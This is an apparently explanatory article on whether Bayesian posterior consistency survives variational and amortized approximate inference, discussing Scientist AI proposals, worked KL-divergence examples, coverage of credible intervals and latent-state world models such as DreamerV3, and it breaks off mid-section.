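# Whether consistency guarantees survive approximate inference in neural world models

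## What consistency promises for an exact posterior

Bayesian inference assigns a probability to each candidate explanation of the data and updates those probabilities by a fixed rule with each observation. The updated probabilities, called the posterior, are consistent if, given enough data, almost all of the probability ends up on the true explanation or very near it. Mathematicians have proved consistency theorems since Joseph Doob's result of 1949. These theorems apply to the exact probabilities that the rule defines, but large neural networks only approximate them, with errors that the theorems do not cover. Some proposals for safe AI systems depend on the approximations behaving as the exact probabilities would.

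A theory is one complete hypothesis about how the observations arise. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, define it as a probability distribution over possible observations. The prior is the probability that a theory has before any data come in. The likelihood is the probability of the actual data if the theory is true. Bayes' rule multiplies the two and rescales the products so that they add up to one:

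P(theory | data) = P(theory) × P(data | theory) / [sum over all theories of P(theory) × P(data | theory)]

The result is the exact posterior. Predictions are averages of the theories' forecasts, with each forecast weighted by its theory's posterior probability.

A neural world model is a neural network that predicts what a system will observe, often for a given course of action. Such models can represent uncertainty in different ways. One design uses a distribution over explicit theories, such as causal diagrams, with a network that generates theories in proportion to their plausibility. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes this design for Scientist AI, a system that explains data and answers questions without pursuing goals. The paper contrasts it with most earlier work combining deep learning with Bayesian statistics, where the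 uncertainty is over the network's weights and every setting of the weights counts as a theory. A world model can also have latent states, which represent conditions of the environment that nobody observes directly. The network infers a vector for the latent state at each time step, while training commonly settles on a single value for the weights that describe how the states evolve.

### Consistency and contraction

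A posterior is consistent at a given truth if, when that truth generates the data, the posterior probability of any neighbourhood around it tends to one as the number of observations n grows. The contraction rate describes how fast the posterior concentrates around the truth, which consistency alone does not specify. *Sparse Priors for Efficient Distribution Learning* (2026) defines a posterior as contracting at rate ε_n if the probability of lying further than M_n × ε_n from the truth goes to zero for every sequence M_n that grows without bound, however slowly. Roughly, nearly all the posterior mass lies in a ball around the truth whose radius shrinks like ε_n.

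For smooth models with a fixed number of parameters, the radius shrinks like 1/√n, so four times the data halves it. The prior stops mattering in the limit. When the unknown is a function that can't be described by a finite list of parameters, the rate depends heavily on the prior.

A rate also depends on how distance is measured. Most of the theory uses the Hellinger distance, which compares whole distributions of data, and *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) lists the extension to other distances as a major open problem. Its example is canonical correlation analysis, which finds the directions along which two sets of variables move together. A rate for the full covariance matrix does not directly give a rate for the leading directions. Similarly, a world model's overall predictions may converge quickly while its answer to one specific question converges slowly.

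### Doob's theorem and Schwartz's theorem

Doob's theorem guarantees consistency under weak assumptions. *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (Miller, 2018) gives the full statement and proof. Suppose the true theory is drawn from the prior and generates independent observations. If different theories always imply different distributions of the data (a condition called identifiability), and a technical measurability condition holds, then with probability one the posterior is consistent. The proof works because an infinite run of data reveals the long-run frequency of every event, which determines the distribution and therefore the theory. The posterior probability of any set of theories is a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its present one. Because this martingale is bounded, it converges. Its limit is the probability of the set given all the data, which is one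 if the set contains the true theory and zero otherwise.

In this theorem, "with probability one" means probability under the prior, so consistency is guaranteed only on some set of truths to which the prior gives probability one. If the prior puts all its mass on a single theory, the theorem still holds, but consistency fails at every other truth. Miller thinks this familiar objection misses the point, because under a sensible prior over a finite-dimensional space, one whose density is positive everywhere, the exceptional set has zero volume. That reply covers a network with a fixed number of weights, except that swapping two hidden units leaves the network's predictions unchanged, so different weights can define the same distribution and no amount of data will separate them. *A Bayesian approach to functional regression* (2023) handles a similar symmetry, among the labels of its regression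 components, by proving consistency only up to a relabelling. For a network, the sensible target is likewise the function that the weights compute, rather than the weights themselves.

Miller concedes that nobody can use the theorem to check a particular truth, and that in infinite-dimensional models the exceptional set can be very large even under a prior that looks well chosen. Kleijn (2016), in *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits*, recounts David Freedman's result from the 1960s that, among all pairs of a truth and a prior, those with a consistent posterior form a topologically negligible set. Many statisticians concluded that Bayesian methods were unfit for infinite-dimensional problems. Kleijn concludes only that a condition on the prior was missing, and notes that Lorraine Schwartz had already found one.

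Schwartz's condition uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For distributions Q and P, KL(Q||P) is the average of log(Q/P) under Q, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. The divergence is zero only when Q and P coincide, and it is not symmetric. When Q is the truth and P is a rival theory, it measures how far the rival's log likelihood falls below the truth's per observation, on average.

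Schwartz's theorem of 1965 guarantees consistency at a specific truth if the prior puts enough mass near it and there are tests that distinguish it from the alternatives. Enough prior mass means that for every δ > 0, the prior gives positive probability to the theories with KL(truth||theory) below δ. A test is a rule that uses n observations to decide whether they came from the truth or from a theory outside a chosen neighbourhood of it. As n grows, the test's probability of wrongly rejecting the truth must go to zero, and so must its probability of wrongly accepting the truth, uniformly over all theories outside the neighbourhood.

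We can see why this suffices by writing the posterior mass outside the neighbourhood as a fraction and dividing its numerator and denominator by the likelihood of the truth. The denominator is then the prior-weighted sum of all theories' likelihood ratios. The log-likelihood of a theory within δ of the truth falls below the truth's by at most about δ nats per observation. So if such theories have some prior mass however small δ is, the denominator shrinks no faster than roughly e^(−δn). The tests make the numerator shrink at a fixed exponential rate, so choosing δ below that rate shows that the fraction goes to zero.

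The same argument gives a contraction rate once its conditions are made quantitative. The theorem in *Posterior Consistency under dependent errors in non-linear inverse problems* (2026) requires the prior to assign probability of at least e^(−Anε²), for some constant A, to the theories whose total divergence from the truth over n observations is at most nε², with a similar limit on the variance of the log likelihood ratio. If the prior puts too little mass near the truth, this condition holds only for a larger ε, so the rate is slower.

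Schwartz's conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Kleijn's counterexample is a density supported on an interval of length one at an unknown location. Shifting the interval even slightly makes the divergence infinite, because the true density gives positive probability to a region where the shifted density is zero. No prior can satisfy Schwartz's condition in this model, yet the posterior still concentrates around the true location.

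### True theory dominance

Much of this trouble disappears when the theories are countable, meaning that they can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Finite programs and finite causal diagrams with discrete settings are countable. For countable theories, Bengio and colleagues prove what they call true theory dominance (Proposition 3.1 of their paper on the Bayesian oracle). The result assumes that no two theories define the same distribution, that the observations are i.i.d. (independent draws from the same true theory), and that the true theory has positive prior probability. Then, with probability one, the posterior probability of the true theory tends to one, and from some point on it is higher than that of any rival.

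The proof follows easily from Doob's theorem, which guarantees consistency except on a set of theories with prior probability zero. A theory with positive prior probability cannot belong to that set, so the posterior is consistent at that theory.

The log posterior odds show the mechanism more directly. By Bayes' rule the normalising sum cancels, and

log odds after n observations = log prior odds + sum over the n observations of log [P(observation | truth) / P(observation | rival)]

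Each term in the sum has mean KL(truth||rival), which is positive because the two theories differ. By the law of large numbers, the log odds grow in proportion to n, so the odds grow exponentially. With finitely many rivals, this is enough to prove consistency. With infinitely many, the proof also requires Doob's theorem, because each rival's probability could go to zero while their total probability does not.

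Suppose the truth starts with prior odds of 1 to 1,000 against one rival, and the divergence is 0.1 nats per observation. The log prior odds are −log 1,000, or about −6.9. The expected log odds rise by 0.1 with each observation, so they reach zero (even odds) after about 69 observations. After 115, they correspond to odds of roughly 99 to 1 in favour of the truth. The prior matters only through its logarithm, so starting at odds of one to a million would only double the 69 observations to 138. The divergence matters much more. If it were 0.001 nats, reaching even odds from the original prior would take about 6,900 observations.

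These are averages, and single runs vary widely around them. Suppose the two theories are bell curves with unit variance whose means differ by 0.45, a divergence of about 0.1. After 69 observations, the log odds have a standard deviation of about 3.7, so in roughly a third of runs the odds are more than 40 times higher or lower than their typical value. Reaching odds of 99 to 1 for the true theory in about 98% of runs takes about 260 observations. Bengio and colleagues state in Proposition 3.1 that a point of no return exists, but they give no such figure, and the rate depends on further assumptions about the prior and the theories.

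The consistency guarantee also depends on the i.i.d. condition. Bengio and colleagues construct two theories that disagree about the first observation and agree about everything after it. If the first observation happens to favour the false theory, no later evidence can correct the posterior. For dependent data, they show only that, for any δ between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior probability of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior probability.

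The consistency result fails if the prior gives the truth zero probability. Their example is a fair coin, with the prior split equally between a theory that favours heads and one that favours tails by the same amount. The log odds between the two theories follow an unbiased random walk, so the posterior swings from near-certainty in one to near-certainty in the other infinitely often. When the data are i.i.d. and the prior excludes the truth, the most one can say is that the posterior concentrates on the theories with the smallest divergence from the truth, and in this example the two theories are tied.

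From here on, we assume that the truth is among the theories, which is a generous assumption for a model of the whole world. Castillo (2024), in *Bayesian nonparametric statistics*, mostly makes the same assumption and treats the resulting theorems as a benchmark for what is possible when the model is already reasonably well known.

### Why exact inference is out of reach

An exact posterior is hard to compute because the denominator of Bayes' rule is a sum over every theory. In one test problem, Bengio and colleagues let each theory be a string of ten binary digits, which gives 1,024 theories, few enough for a computer to sum over almost instantly. Strings of 300 digits would give about 2 × 10^90 theories, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The likelihood of a single theory can be just as hard to compute. To find the probability that it rained given that the grass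 is wet, one has to add up every other way the grass could have got wet, including causes not mentioned in the question.

Even approximate inference is computationally hard in general. *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Huggins, 2013) explains the relevant results. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables, each with a table of its probabilities given its direct causes. Gregory Cooper showed in 1990 that computing a conditional probability exactly in such a network is NP-hard, because one can encode any logical satisfiability problem as a network. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby showed in 1993 that approximation is also NP-hard, whether the answer must be within a fixed margin ε of the true probability p or within a factor of 1 + ε. Randomness does not help, because an efficient randomised algorithm that succeeds with high probability would imply NP ⊆ RP, which complexity theorists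 consider almost as unlikely as P = NP.

These worst-case results rule out a method that works efficiently on every network, but a given network may still be easy. Dagum and Luby later found an efficient randomised algorithm for networks without extreme conditional probabilities, where no entry in a variable's table is vastly larger than another entry for the same outcome. Huggins concludes that inference is hard because of near-determinism. This is a problem for world models, since much of the world follows rules that almost always hold.

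### What people compute instead

Variational inference replaces the sum with an optimisation. The modeller picks a family of manageable distributions, such as those that treat the unknowns as independent, and looks for the member Q with the smallest KL(Q||exact posterior). This divergence contains the intractable sum, but the ELBO, which equals log P(data) − KL(Q||exact posterior), can be computed. Since log P(data) does not depend on Q, raising the ELBO lowers the divergence. The result can be no better than the best member of the family. Castillo describes variational inference as a popular choice for large models and deep networks.

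Markov chain Monte Carlo, or MCMC, takes a random walk through the theories. In the simplest version, the algorithm proposes a small change to the current theory and computes prior times likelihood before and after. It always accepts a change that raises this value, and accepts one that lowers it with probability equal to the new value divided by the old. The algorithm uses only this ratio, so the posterior's denominator cancels. Under mild conditions, the share of time the walk spends on each theory converges to that theory's exact posterior probability. Convergence can take very long, particularly when the plausible theories form separate clusters and the walk has to pass through implausible theories to get from one cluster to another.

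Amortized inference trains one network to output posterior samples or predictions for many queries, so each answer then requires only a run of the network instead of a fresh inference computation. GFlowNets are an example. They build theories step by step and are trained to sample each one with probability proportional to its prior times its likelihood. Bengio and colleagues choose this approach for Scientist AI because they consider MCMC too slow and inaccurate, and because a trained network may generalise to configurations absent from its training data.

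How far an approximation Q is from the exact posterior depends on the measure. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions give the same event. Suppose the exact posterior splits evenly between two distant clusters of theories, and Q reproduces one cluster perfectly but omits the other. The total variation is then one half, KL(Q||posterior) is log 2 (about 0.69 nats), and KL(posterior||Q) is infinite. If the omitted cluster held only 1% of the posterior, the total variation would be 0.01 and KL(Q||posterior) would be about 0.01 nats, which a modeller watching the ELBO would hardly notice. KL(posterior||Q) would still be infinite.

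### More data and more compute

Consistency theorems describe what the exact posterior does in the data limit, as the number of observations goes to infinity. In the compute limit, the data stay fixed while the effort put into inference grows, through more steps, a larger network or longer training. The best outcome in the compute limit is the exact posterior for the data at hand, which can favour a false theory. After 30 observations in the example above, the expected log odds under exact inference are −3.9, or about 50 to 1 against the truth. Unlimited data alone will not correct a fixed flaw in an approximation. Finding the truth in practice requires more data and more accurate inference together, because every new observation changes the posterior that the inference has to match.

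The Scientist AI paper's central technical promise is that the network's outputs converge to the correct probabilities in the limit of increasing compute. Bengio and colleagues write that "increasing computational power reliably improves accuracy". They argue that the training objective has a unique global optimum, which is the desired probability. For a GFlowNet, a training loss of exactly zero means exact sampling. The network learns from synthetic examples that the world model generates, and training scores it against a target that a computer can evaluate, so the supply of real data does not limit how well it can approximate the posterior. They contrast this with training language models on human text, where the data do impose a limit. They also name exceptions where the conditional probability is undefined, which they regard as avoidable.

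The claim about the optimum is sound, but more compute may not bring a network to that optimum. The same paper compares training to a blind person's search for every mountain on Earth with only an altimeter. The searcher may guess well from the terrain already covered, but can't be sure of finding every mountain without visiting every spot. For a finite list of theories, a search with enough compute would eventually check every theory, but only by doing all the work of the original sum. With less compute, "reliably" is too strong, because a network can train for a long time with no visible gain and still have missed a whole region of plausible theories.

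## How much error variational inference can make and still find the truth

Doob's and Schwartz's theorems do not cover the variational posterior, the member of a chosen family of distributions closest to the exact posterior. But if its KL divergence from the exact posterior is small enough, it inherits the exact posterior's consistency. The divergence can be fairly large without preventing the variational posterior from finding the truth, but it must be very small for the stated uncertainty to be accurate.

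### How KL error limits the mass on wrong theories

The argument starts from a formula due to the mathematicians Monroe Donsker and S. R. S. Varadhan. For any distributions Q and P over theories, and any function h that assigns a number to each theory,

average of h under Q ≤ KL(Q||P) + log(average of e^h under P)

To prove it, we multiply P by e^h and rescale the result to add up to one. The right-hand side minus the left-hand side is then the KL divergence from Q to this reweighted distribution, and a KL divergence is never negative.

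Now let P be the exact posterior and let A be a set of wrong theories, such as all those further than some distance from the truth. Set h equal to log(1/P(A)) for the theories in A and to zero for the rest. The average of h under Q is Q(A) × log(1/P(A)). In the average of e^h under P, the theories in A contribute P(A) × 1/P(A) = 1 and the rest contribute 1 − P(A), so the total is below 2. Rearranging gives

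Q(A) ≤ (KL(Q||P) + log 2) / log(1/P(A))

In the earlier example, two theories differ by 0.1 nats per observation and the truth starts at odds of 1 to 1,000. After about 1,070 observations, the exact posterior typically gives the false theory a probability of e^(−100). For an approximation with a KL error of 10 nats, the inequality limits the probability of the false theory to (10 + 0.69)/100, or 10.7%. This limit is nearly tight, since an approximation that gives the false theory 10.3% would have an error of almost exactly 10 nats. With ten times as much data and the same error, the limit falls to about 1%.

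Under Schwartz's conditions, the exact posterior's mass outside a fixed neighbourhood of the truth shrinks roughly like e^(−cn) for some constant c. The upper bound on Q(A) is then about KL(Q||P)/(cn), which goes to zero whenever the KL error grows more slowly than n. Consistency therefore survives an error that stays at 10 nats or grows like √n, but an error of 0.1 nats per observation can destroy it. In the two-theory example, an error of that size grows as fast as log(1/P(A)), and the inequality then allows Q to put all its mass on the false theory.

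The inequality only helps once the exact posterior has concentrated on the true theory. After 30 observations in the same example, the exact posterior typically still gives more weight to the false theory, and an approximation that drops the true theory has a KL error of only 0.02 nats. After 1,070 observations, dropping it would produce an error of about 100 nats.

An approximation can find the truth and still be useless for any calculation that depends on how unlikely the other theories are. The exact posterior gives the false theory a probability of e^(−100), about 4 × 10^(−44), while an approximation Q with a KL error of 10 nats may give it a probability of 0.1. The error would have to be below about 0.00009 nats to guarantee that Q gives the false theory a probability of less than one in a million. The inequality also sets no lower limit on Q(A), so Q can give zero probability to a theory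 that has non-negligible probability under the exact posterior.

### The contraction rate of a variational posterior

How large the KL error is depends on the family. Zhang and Gao (2017), in *Convergence Rates of Variational Posterior Distributions*, derived a contraction rate that makes this dependence explicit. They prove that, up to a constant factor, the expected squared distance between the truth and a theory drawn from the variational posterior is at most

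ε_n² + γ_n²

where ε_n is the contraction rate of the exact posterior, and γ_n² is the smallest expected KL(Q||exact posterior) that the family can achieve, divided by n. Since γ_n² is an error per observation, the variational posterior converges to the truth if its total KL error grows more slowly than n, just as the inequality suggests.

The theorem has three conditions, which closely resemble the quantitative version of Schwartz's:

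- For every radius ε above ε_n, there is a test that tells the truth apart from theories further away than about ε, with error probabilities of at most e^(−Cnε²). The test only has to work within a chosen subset of the theories.
- The prior probability of all theories outside that subset is at most e^(−Cnε²).
- The prior gives probability of at least e^(−C₂nε_n²) to theories close to the truth.

In the last condition, "close" means having a small Rényi divergence of order above one. This divergence is never smaller than the KL divergence, and it is especially large when a theory gives very low probability to something that is common under the truth. The proof needs this stronger condition because it applies the Donsker–Varadhan formula with h proportional to the distance from the truth. The average of e^h under the exact posterior then cannot be too large, so the posterior cannot put even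 a small amount of mass on very distant theories.

To bound γ_n², Zhang and Gao avoid the exact posterior altogether. They show that γ_n² is at most

(1/n) × [KL(Q||prior) + average under Q of KL(truth||theory)]

for any Q in the family, where KL(truth||theory) covers all n observations together. So the family needs only one member that sits near the truth without being too far from the prior. It does not need a member that looks like the exact posterior. This is why mean-field families, which treat the unknowns as independent, often do well. If the prior also treats the unknowns as independent, it is enough for the prior to give probability of at least e^(−Cnε_n²) to a box of parameter values near the truth, meaning a set with a separate range for each parameter.

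Zhang and Gao check this for several models. When the unknown is a smooth function and the data are noisy measurements of its coefficients, the mean-field posterior converges at the best possible rate up to a logarithmic factor, even though the exact posterior is not a product of independent parts. They also estimate an unknown density with a mixture of bell-shaped curves. Practitioners usually add a latent variable for each observation, recording which curve it came from, to make the computation easier. These extra variables loosen the ELBO but don't change the rate.

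Mean-field inference can also fail completely. Suppose we take n noisy measurements of a signal that stays constant for long stretches and jumps only occasionally. The prior gives each level a high probability of being exactly equal to the one before. The best possible total squared error for a signal with k pieces is of order k log n, which is about 35 for five pieces and 1,000 measurements, ignoring constants. The mean-field posterior's error is of order n in the worst case, no better than using each noisy measurement as the estimate of its level. This happens because the mean-field approximation is a product of continuous distributions, which gives zero probability to two neighbouring levels being exactly equal. The variational posterior is therefore the same as the exact posterior under a prior in which all n levels are unrelated.

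A family in which each level may depend on the previous one restores the k log n rate. Zhang and Gao describe their negative result as the first in the literature on the statistical convergence of mean-field inference. The result matters for world models because many of the things they represent persist from one moment to the next. An approximation that ignores this persistence adds error with every observation, so the total grows in proportion to n.

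The rate in the theorem is an upper bound, and a variational posterior sometimes converges faster than the exact one. One of Zhang and Gao's examples is a regression where only a few of many possible causes matter. With the commonly used Laplace prior, the exact posterior spreads its probability over theories with far too many causes. If the variational family contains only normal distributions with a tiny fixed variance, variational inference nearly reproduces the LASSO, a standard method for finding the causes that matter, and recovers them at a nearly optimal rate. But the modeller chose the variance in advance, so the width of the resulting distribution doesn't measure how uncertain we should be.

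If the model class does not contain the true distribution, the bound gains a term for the Rényi divergence between the true distribution and the member of the class used to approximate it. For independent observations, this term does not shrink as data accumulate, so the bound levels off at a distance that depends on how wrong the model is.

### Tempering removes the need for tests

It can be hard to show that suitable tests exist for a large model. We can avoid needing them by raising the likelihood to a power α between 0 and 1 before applying Bayes' rule. This gives a tempered (or fractional) posterior, proportional to prior × likelihood^α, in which the data count for less.

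Tests are needed because a wrong theory can fit the data well by luck. The ratio of a wrong theory's likelihood to the truth's typically shrinks exponentially with n, but its average over all possible datasets is exactly one, provided every outcome possible under the wrong theory is also possible under the truth. Rare datasets that hugely favour the wrong theory keep the average up, and the tests exclude them. The average of the ratio raised to the power α is e^(−(1−α)nD), where D is the Rényi divergence of order α between the two theories for one observation. This average shrinks exponentially with n, so tests aren't needed to control it.

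Alquier and Ridgway (2017), in *Concentration of tempered posteriors and of their variational approximations*, use this to obtain a simple guarantee. Suppose the family contains a distribution under which the average KL(truth||theory) per observation is at most r, and whose KL divergence from the prior is at most nr. Then the expected Rényi divergence between the truth and a theory drawn from the tempered variational posterior is at most

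r × (1 + α)/(1 − α)

The factor is 3 at α = 0.5, 19 at α = 0.9 and 199 at α = 0.99. It is infinite at α = 1, so letting α approach 1 does not recover the result for ordinary Bayesian inference.

Alquier and Ridgway apply the theorem to matrix completion, the problem of filling in a large table from a few noisy entries, such as predicting how viewers would rate films they have not seen. Practitioners had already used a mean-field approximation on Netflix data with good results, but had no proof of consistency for the Gaussian priors involved. Alquier and Ridgway prove that the tempered version of this approximation converges at the best possible rate, up to logarithmic factors.

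Yang, Pati and Bhattacharya (2017), in *α-Variational Inference with Statistical Guarantees*, extend the approach to models with latent variables. The ELBO then falls short of the log evidence because the distributions over the parameters and the latent variables are both approximations. Yang and colleagues show that approximating the latent variables does little damage when each observation has its own latent variable, independent of the others. They exclude latent states that depend on one another over time, a case where earlier work had shown that mean-field inference can be inconsistent.

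They also treat α = 1, where they reintroduce the tests. They consider this unavoidable because even the exact posterior can fail to contract without the tests.

Tempering changes the distribution that the method approximates. In a smooth model with a fixed number of parameters, setting α = 0.5 doubles the posterior variance, as losing half the data would. This has little effect on where the posterior concentrates, but it changes every stated uncertainty.

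### The centre is right and the spread is wrong

A 95% credible interval contains 95% of the posterior probability for some quantity. Its coverage is how often it contains the true value across repeated datasets. In a smooth model with a fixed number of parameters and plenty of data, 95% intervals from the exact posterior have about 95% coverage. This follows from the Bernstein–von Mises theorem. As the dataset grows, the exact posterior approaches a normal distribution whose width matches the sampling error of its centre, whatever the prior.

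Wang and Blei (2018) prove a variational version of the Bernstein–von Mises theorem in *Frequentist Consistency of Variational Bayes*. They rescale the parameter around its true value, by √n in the standard case, so that the posterior keeps a stable shape as it concentrates. The rescaled variational posterior then converges in total variation to the member of the variational family that is closest, in KL(Q||P), to the limiting normal distribution P. They assume that suitable tests exist and that, near the true value, the prior density is continuous and positive and the log likelihood is approximately quadratic.

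For models with latent variables, the theorem replaces the log likelihood with the best lower bound on it that the restricted distribution over the latent variables allows. The variational posterior converges to the truth only if the parameter value that maximises this bound does too. The maximiser's convergence has to be proved separately for each kind of model, and Wang and Blei prove it for mixture models, regressions with group effects and a model of networks with hidden communities.

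The variational posterior ends up in the right place because the exact posterior shrinks towards a single point, and even a mean-field family can represent a single point. With Gaussian families, the variational mean is also as accurate as the centre of the limiting normal distribution, to leading order. The width is another matter. Suppose the limiting posterior for two parameters is normal, with variance 1 for each and a correlation of 0.9. A mean-field approximation with the correct means and variances s₁² and s₂² has a KL error of

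½ × [(s₁² + s₂²)/(1 − 0.9²) − log s₁² − log s₂²] + constant

Setting the derivatives to zero gives s₁² = s₂² = 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. This is the variance each parameter would have if we knew the other exactly. Mean-field thus keeps 19% of the variance, giving a standard deviation of 0.44 instead of 1. A nominal 95% interval extends 1.96 × 0.44 = 0.85 true standard deviations either side of the centre, and a normal variable falls within that range only 61% of the time.

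Wang and Blei write in their introduction that mean-field recovers each parameter's marginal variance. This contradicts their Lemma 8, which agrees with the calculation above that mean-field matches the diagonal of the inverse covariance matrix and so underestimates the marginal variance whenever parameters are correlated.

The damage depends strongly on the correlation:

| Correlation | Variance kept | KL error (nats) | Coverage of a nominal 95% interval |
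|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 0.14 | 91% |
| 0.9 | 19% | 0.83 | 61% |
| 0.99 | 2% | 1.96 | 22% |

More data does not improve any of these figures. An error of 0.83 nats hardly affects whether inference finds the truth, because it is spread over n observations and n can be in the millions. As data accumulate, the interval shrinks and its centre gets closer to the truth, but the interval stays too narrow by the same factor.

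Coverage also depends on the quantity being estimated. At a correlation of 0.9, the sum of the two parameters has a variance of 3.8 under the exact posterior but 0.38 under mean-field, so a nominal 95% interval for the sum contains the true value about 46% of the time. Their difference has a variance of 0.2 under the exact posterior and 0.38 under mean-field, so its interval is too wide and contains the true value more than 99% of the time. Mean-field generally understates uncertainty, but it can overstate it for a particular prediction, so checking coverage for one quantity does not establish that it is correct for another.

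### When the intervals can be trusted

One sufficient condition is a small total variation distance between the approximation and the exact posterior. *From Tail Universality to Bernstein-von Mises* (2025) uses this condition for semi-implicit variational inference, which builds flexible families by averaging many simple distributions. If this distance is at most ε, a set with 95% of the approximation's mass has at least 95% − ε of the exact posterior's mass. This holds at any sample size, even if the model is not smooth or is wrong.

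This condition is demanding, however. By Pinsker's inequality, total variation is at most √(KL/2), so guaranteeing an ε of 0.05 through the KL divergence requires a divergence of at most 0.005 nats. The result also concerns only probabilities under the exact posterior. A guarantee about coverage of the true value still requires the exact posterior's intervals to contain that value at least as often as their nominal level.

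Another option is to use a richer variational family. Wang and Blei show that a Gaussian family with a full covariance matrix recovers the limiting normal distribution, including its correlations. With latent variables, this is the limit for the substitute likelihood, whose curvature may differ from that of the real likelihood. This approach is hard to scale because a full covariance matrix for a network with a million weights has about 500 billion separate entries.

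Work from 2025 extends the theory to models whose number of parameters grows with the data. *Variational Bernstein-von Mises theorem with increasing parameter dimension* (Yan, Xu and Wang, 2025) proves a finite-sample version for a broad class of latent-variable models. *Stability of Mean-Field Variational Inference* (2025) gives conditions under which the mean of the mean-field approximation is close enough to the posterior's peak to lose no statistical efficiency as an estimate. This strengthens the case for trusting the centre of a mean-field posterior, but its spread is still too narrow.

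The most encouraging results are for sparse Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process is a prior over functions, and exact inference is very slow on large datasets. The sparse variational version summarises the data through a smaller number m of inducing variables. It tends to overestimate uncertainty, the opposite of mean-field's error, because any feature of the function that the inducing variables do not capture keeps its prior spread.

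Travis and Ray (2023), in *Pointwise uncertainty quantification for sparse variational Gaussian process regression*, study intervals for a function's value at a single point, using a prior based on Brownian motion. They find that the intervals are reliable, though conservative, when the prior is well calibrated and there are enough inducing variables. They also show that, more generally, coverage is at least as good as the exact posterior's when the bias is small. Without such conditions the intervals can be misleading. Even under exact inference, a prior much smoother than the true function produces intervals that miss the function's peaks, because the estimate flattens them by more than the interval's width.

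In *Uncertainty quantification for sparse spectral variational approximations in Gaussian process regression*, Nieman, Szabo and van Zanten (2022) prove guarantees and limits for the coverage of these methods, and work out how many inducing variables are necessary and sufficient for the best possible contraction rate. Their simulations show similar behaviour for a wider range of inducing variables than their proofs cover. When the approximation is too crude, the user can add inducing variables. A mean-field family has no comparable setting, because it leaves out the correlations however long the computation runs.

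One can also correct the intervals afterwards. *A Generalized Tangent Approximation based Variational Inference Framework for Strongly Super-Gaussian Likelihoods* (2025) lists several known corrections. One of them, linear-response variational Bayes, estimates the missing correlations from how the variational means move when the model changes slightly. The paper also investigates whether the tempering power α can improve coverage.

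The two-parameter example suggests that adjusting α alone will not be enough. Tempering divides the mean-field variance by α, so α = 0.19 would restore the correct variance of 1 for each parameter. But the sum and the difference would then each have a variance of 2, instead of the correct 3.8 and 0.2. The interval for the sum would still cover only about 84% of the time, and the interval for the difference would be more than three times as wide as it should be.

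*Bend to Mend* (2025) argues that valid intervals require more than a corrected variance. It proposes a recalibration that brings variational intervals to their nominal coverage, with theoretical guarantees and a similar amount of computation. If the method works as described, it corrects the intervals for the quantities that the user chooses to recalibrate. It would not recover the correct probability of each theory, which a calculation over the whole posterior requires.

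All of this takes the exact posterior as the standard, which makes sense only if the model is right. *Variational bagging* (2025) points out that when the truth is not among the theories, even exact credible intervals generally have the wrong coverage, because the width of the posterior no longer matches the sampling error of its centre. This is probably the more relevant case for a model of the real world. The paper's remedy is based on bagging, repeating the inference on random resamples of the data and combining the results. The variation between resamples reflects the real sampling error, whether or not the model is correct.

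### Getting to the optimum

The rate theorems and the variational Bernstein–von Mises theorem describe the distribution that maximises the ELBO over the whole family. In practice, an algorithm improves the ELBO step by step and can stop at a local optimum, where no small change helps but a better solution exists elsewhere.

For some models, an algorithm provably gets close enough to the optimum. Alquier and Ridgway analyse stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the approximation in small steps using noisy estimates of the objective's slope. They assume that the objective is convex, so the algorithm cannot get stuck at a worse local optimum, and that its slope does not change too abruptly. After T steps, the error bound exceeds the bound for the true optimum by a term that shrinks like 1/√T. Logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum of inputs, satisfies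 these assumptions if the covariance of the approximation is suitably restricted.

In Zhang and Gao's example with the signal that occasionally jumps, dynamic programming can find the exact optimum within the family that allows dependence between neighbouring levels, in a number of operations proportional to n³. Wang and Blei cite a result by Zhang and Zhou (2017) that, for networks with hidden communities, updating a mean-field approximation one part at a time reaches the best possible rate within about log n rounds.

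Variational inference can find the truth without reaching the exact optimum. The inequality for Q(A) holds for every approximation, including one from an unfinished training run. Since the ELBO equals the log evidence minus the KL error, stopping 50 nats below the best achievable ELBO adds 50 nats to the KL error. If that shortfall stays at 50 nats as the data grow, the approximation still converges to the truth whenever the optimum does.

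A local optimum at the wrong theory is far more harmful. If the optimiser settles on the false theory in the two-theory example, the typical KL error is about 0.1n − 6.9 nats, roughly the log odds in favour of the truth, so it grows with more data. The modeller can't detect this error from the ELBO of a single run because the log evidence is unknown. A second run that found the true theory would have a higher ELBO, by nearly 1,000 nats after 10,000 observations, but if every run misses the true theory, comparing them won't reveal the problem. Alquier and Ridgway's guarantee does not apply to neural networks, because their training objectives are not convex.

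## Why world models with hidden states can learn the wrong dynamics

Most neural world models for control have a latent state at every time step, so each new observation adds another unknown to infer. If the approximation makes a small error about each state, the total KL error grows in proportion to the number of observations, n, which is fast enough to destroy consistency. Training can then settle on the wrong dynamics, and more data will not correct them.

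### How latent-state models learn

The best-known example is DreamerV3. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a system that learns a world model from experience and then trains its behaviour on futures the model predicts. DreamerV3 performed well on more than 150 tasks with a single configuration, and was the first system to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch without human data. It is still a common reference point. *TransDreamerV3* (2025) adds a transformer to it, partly because the original may have too little long-term memory, and *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) treats it as representative of latent world models.

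In this design, an encoder takes the current observation and a summary of the past, and outputs a distribution over the current latent state. A transition network predicts the same latent state from the summary alone, and a decoder reconstructs the observation from the latent state and the summary. The transition network and the decoder define how observations arise, so their weights make up the theory. The encoder only does inference. Training adjusts all three networks together and ends with one setting of the weights, so consistency here means that the learned theory approaches the true one.

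The ELBO for a sequence is a sum over time steps. Each step contributes the log probability that the decoder gives to the observation, minus the KL divergence from the encoder's distribution to the transition network's prediction.

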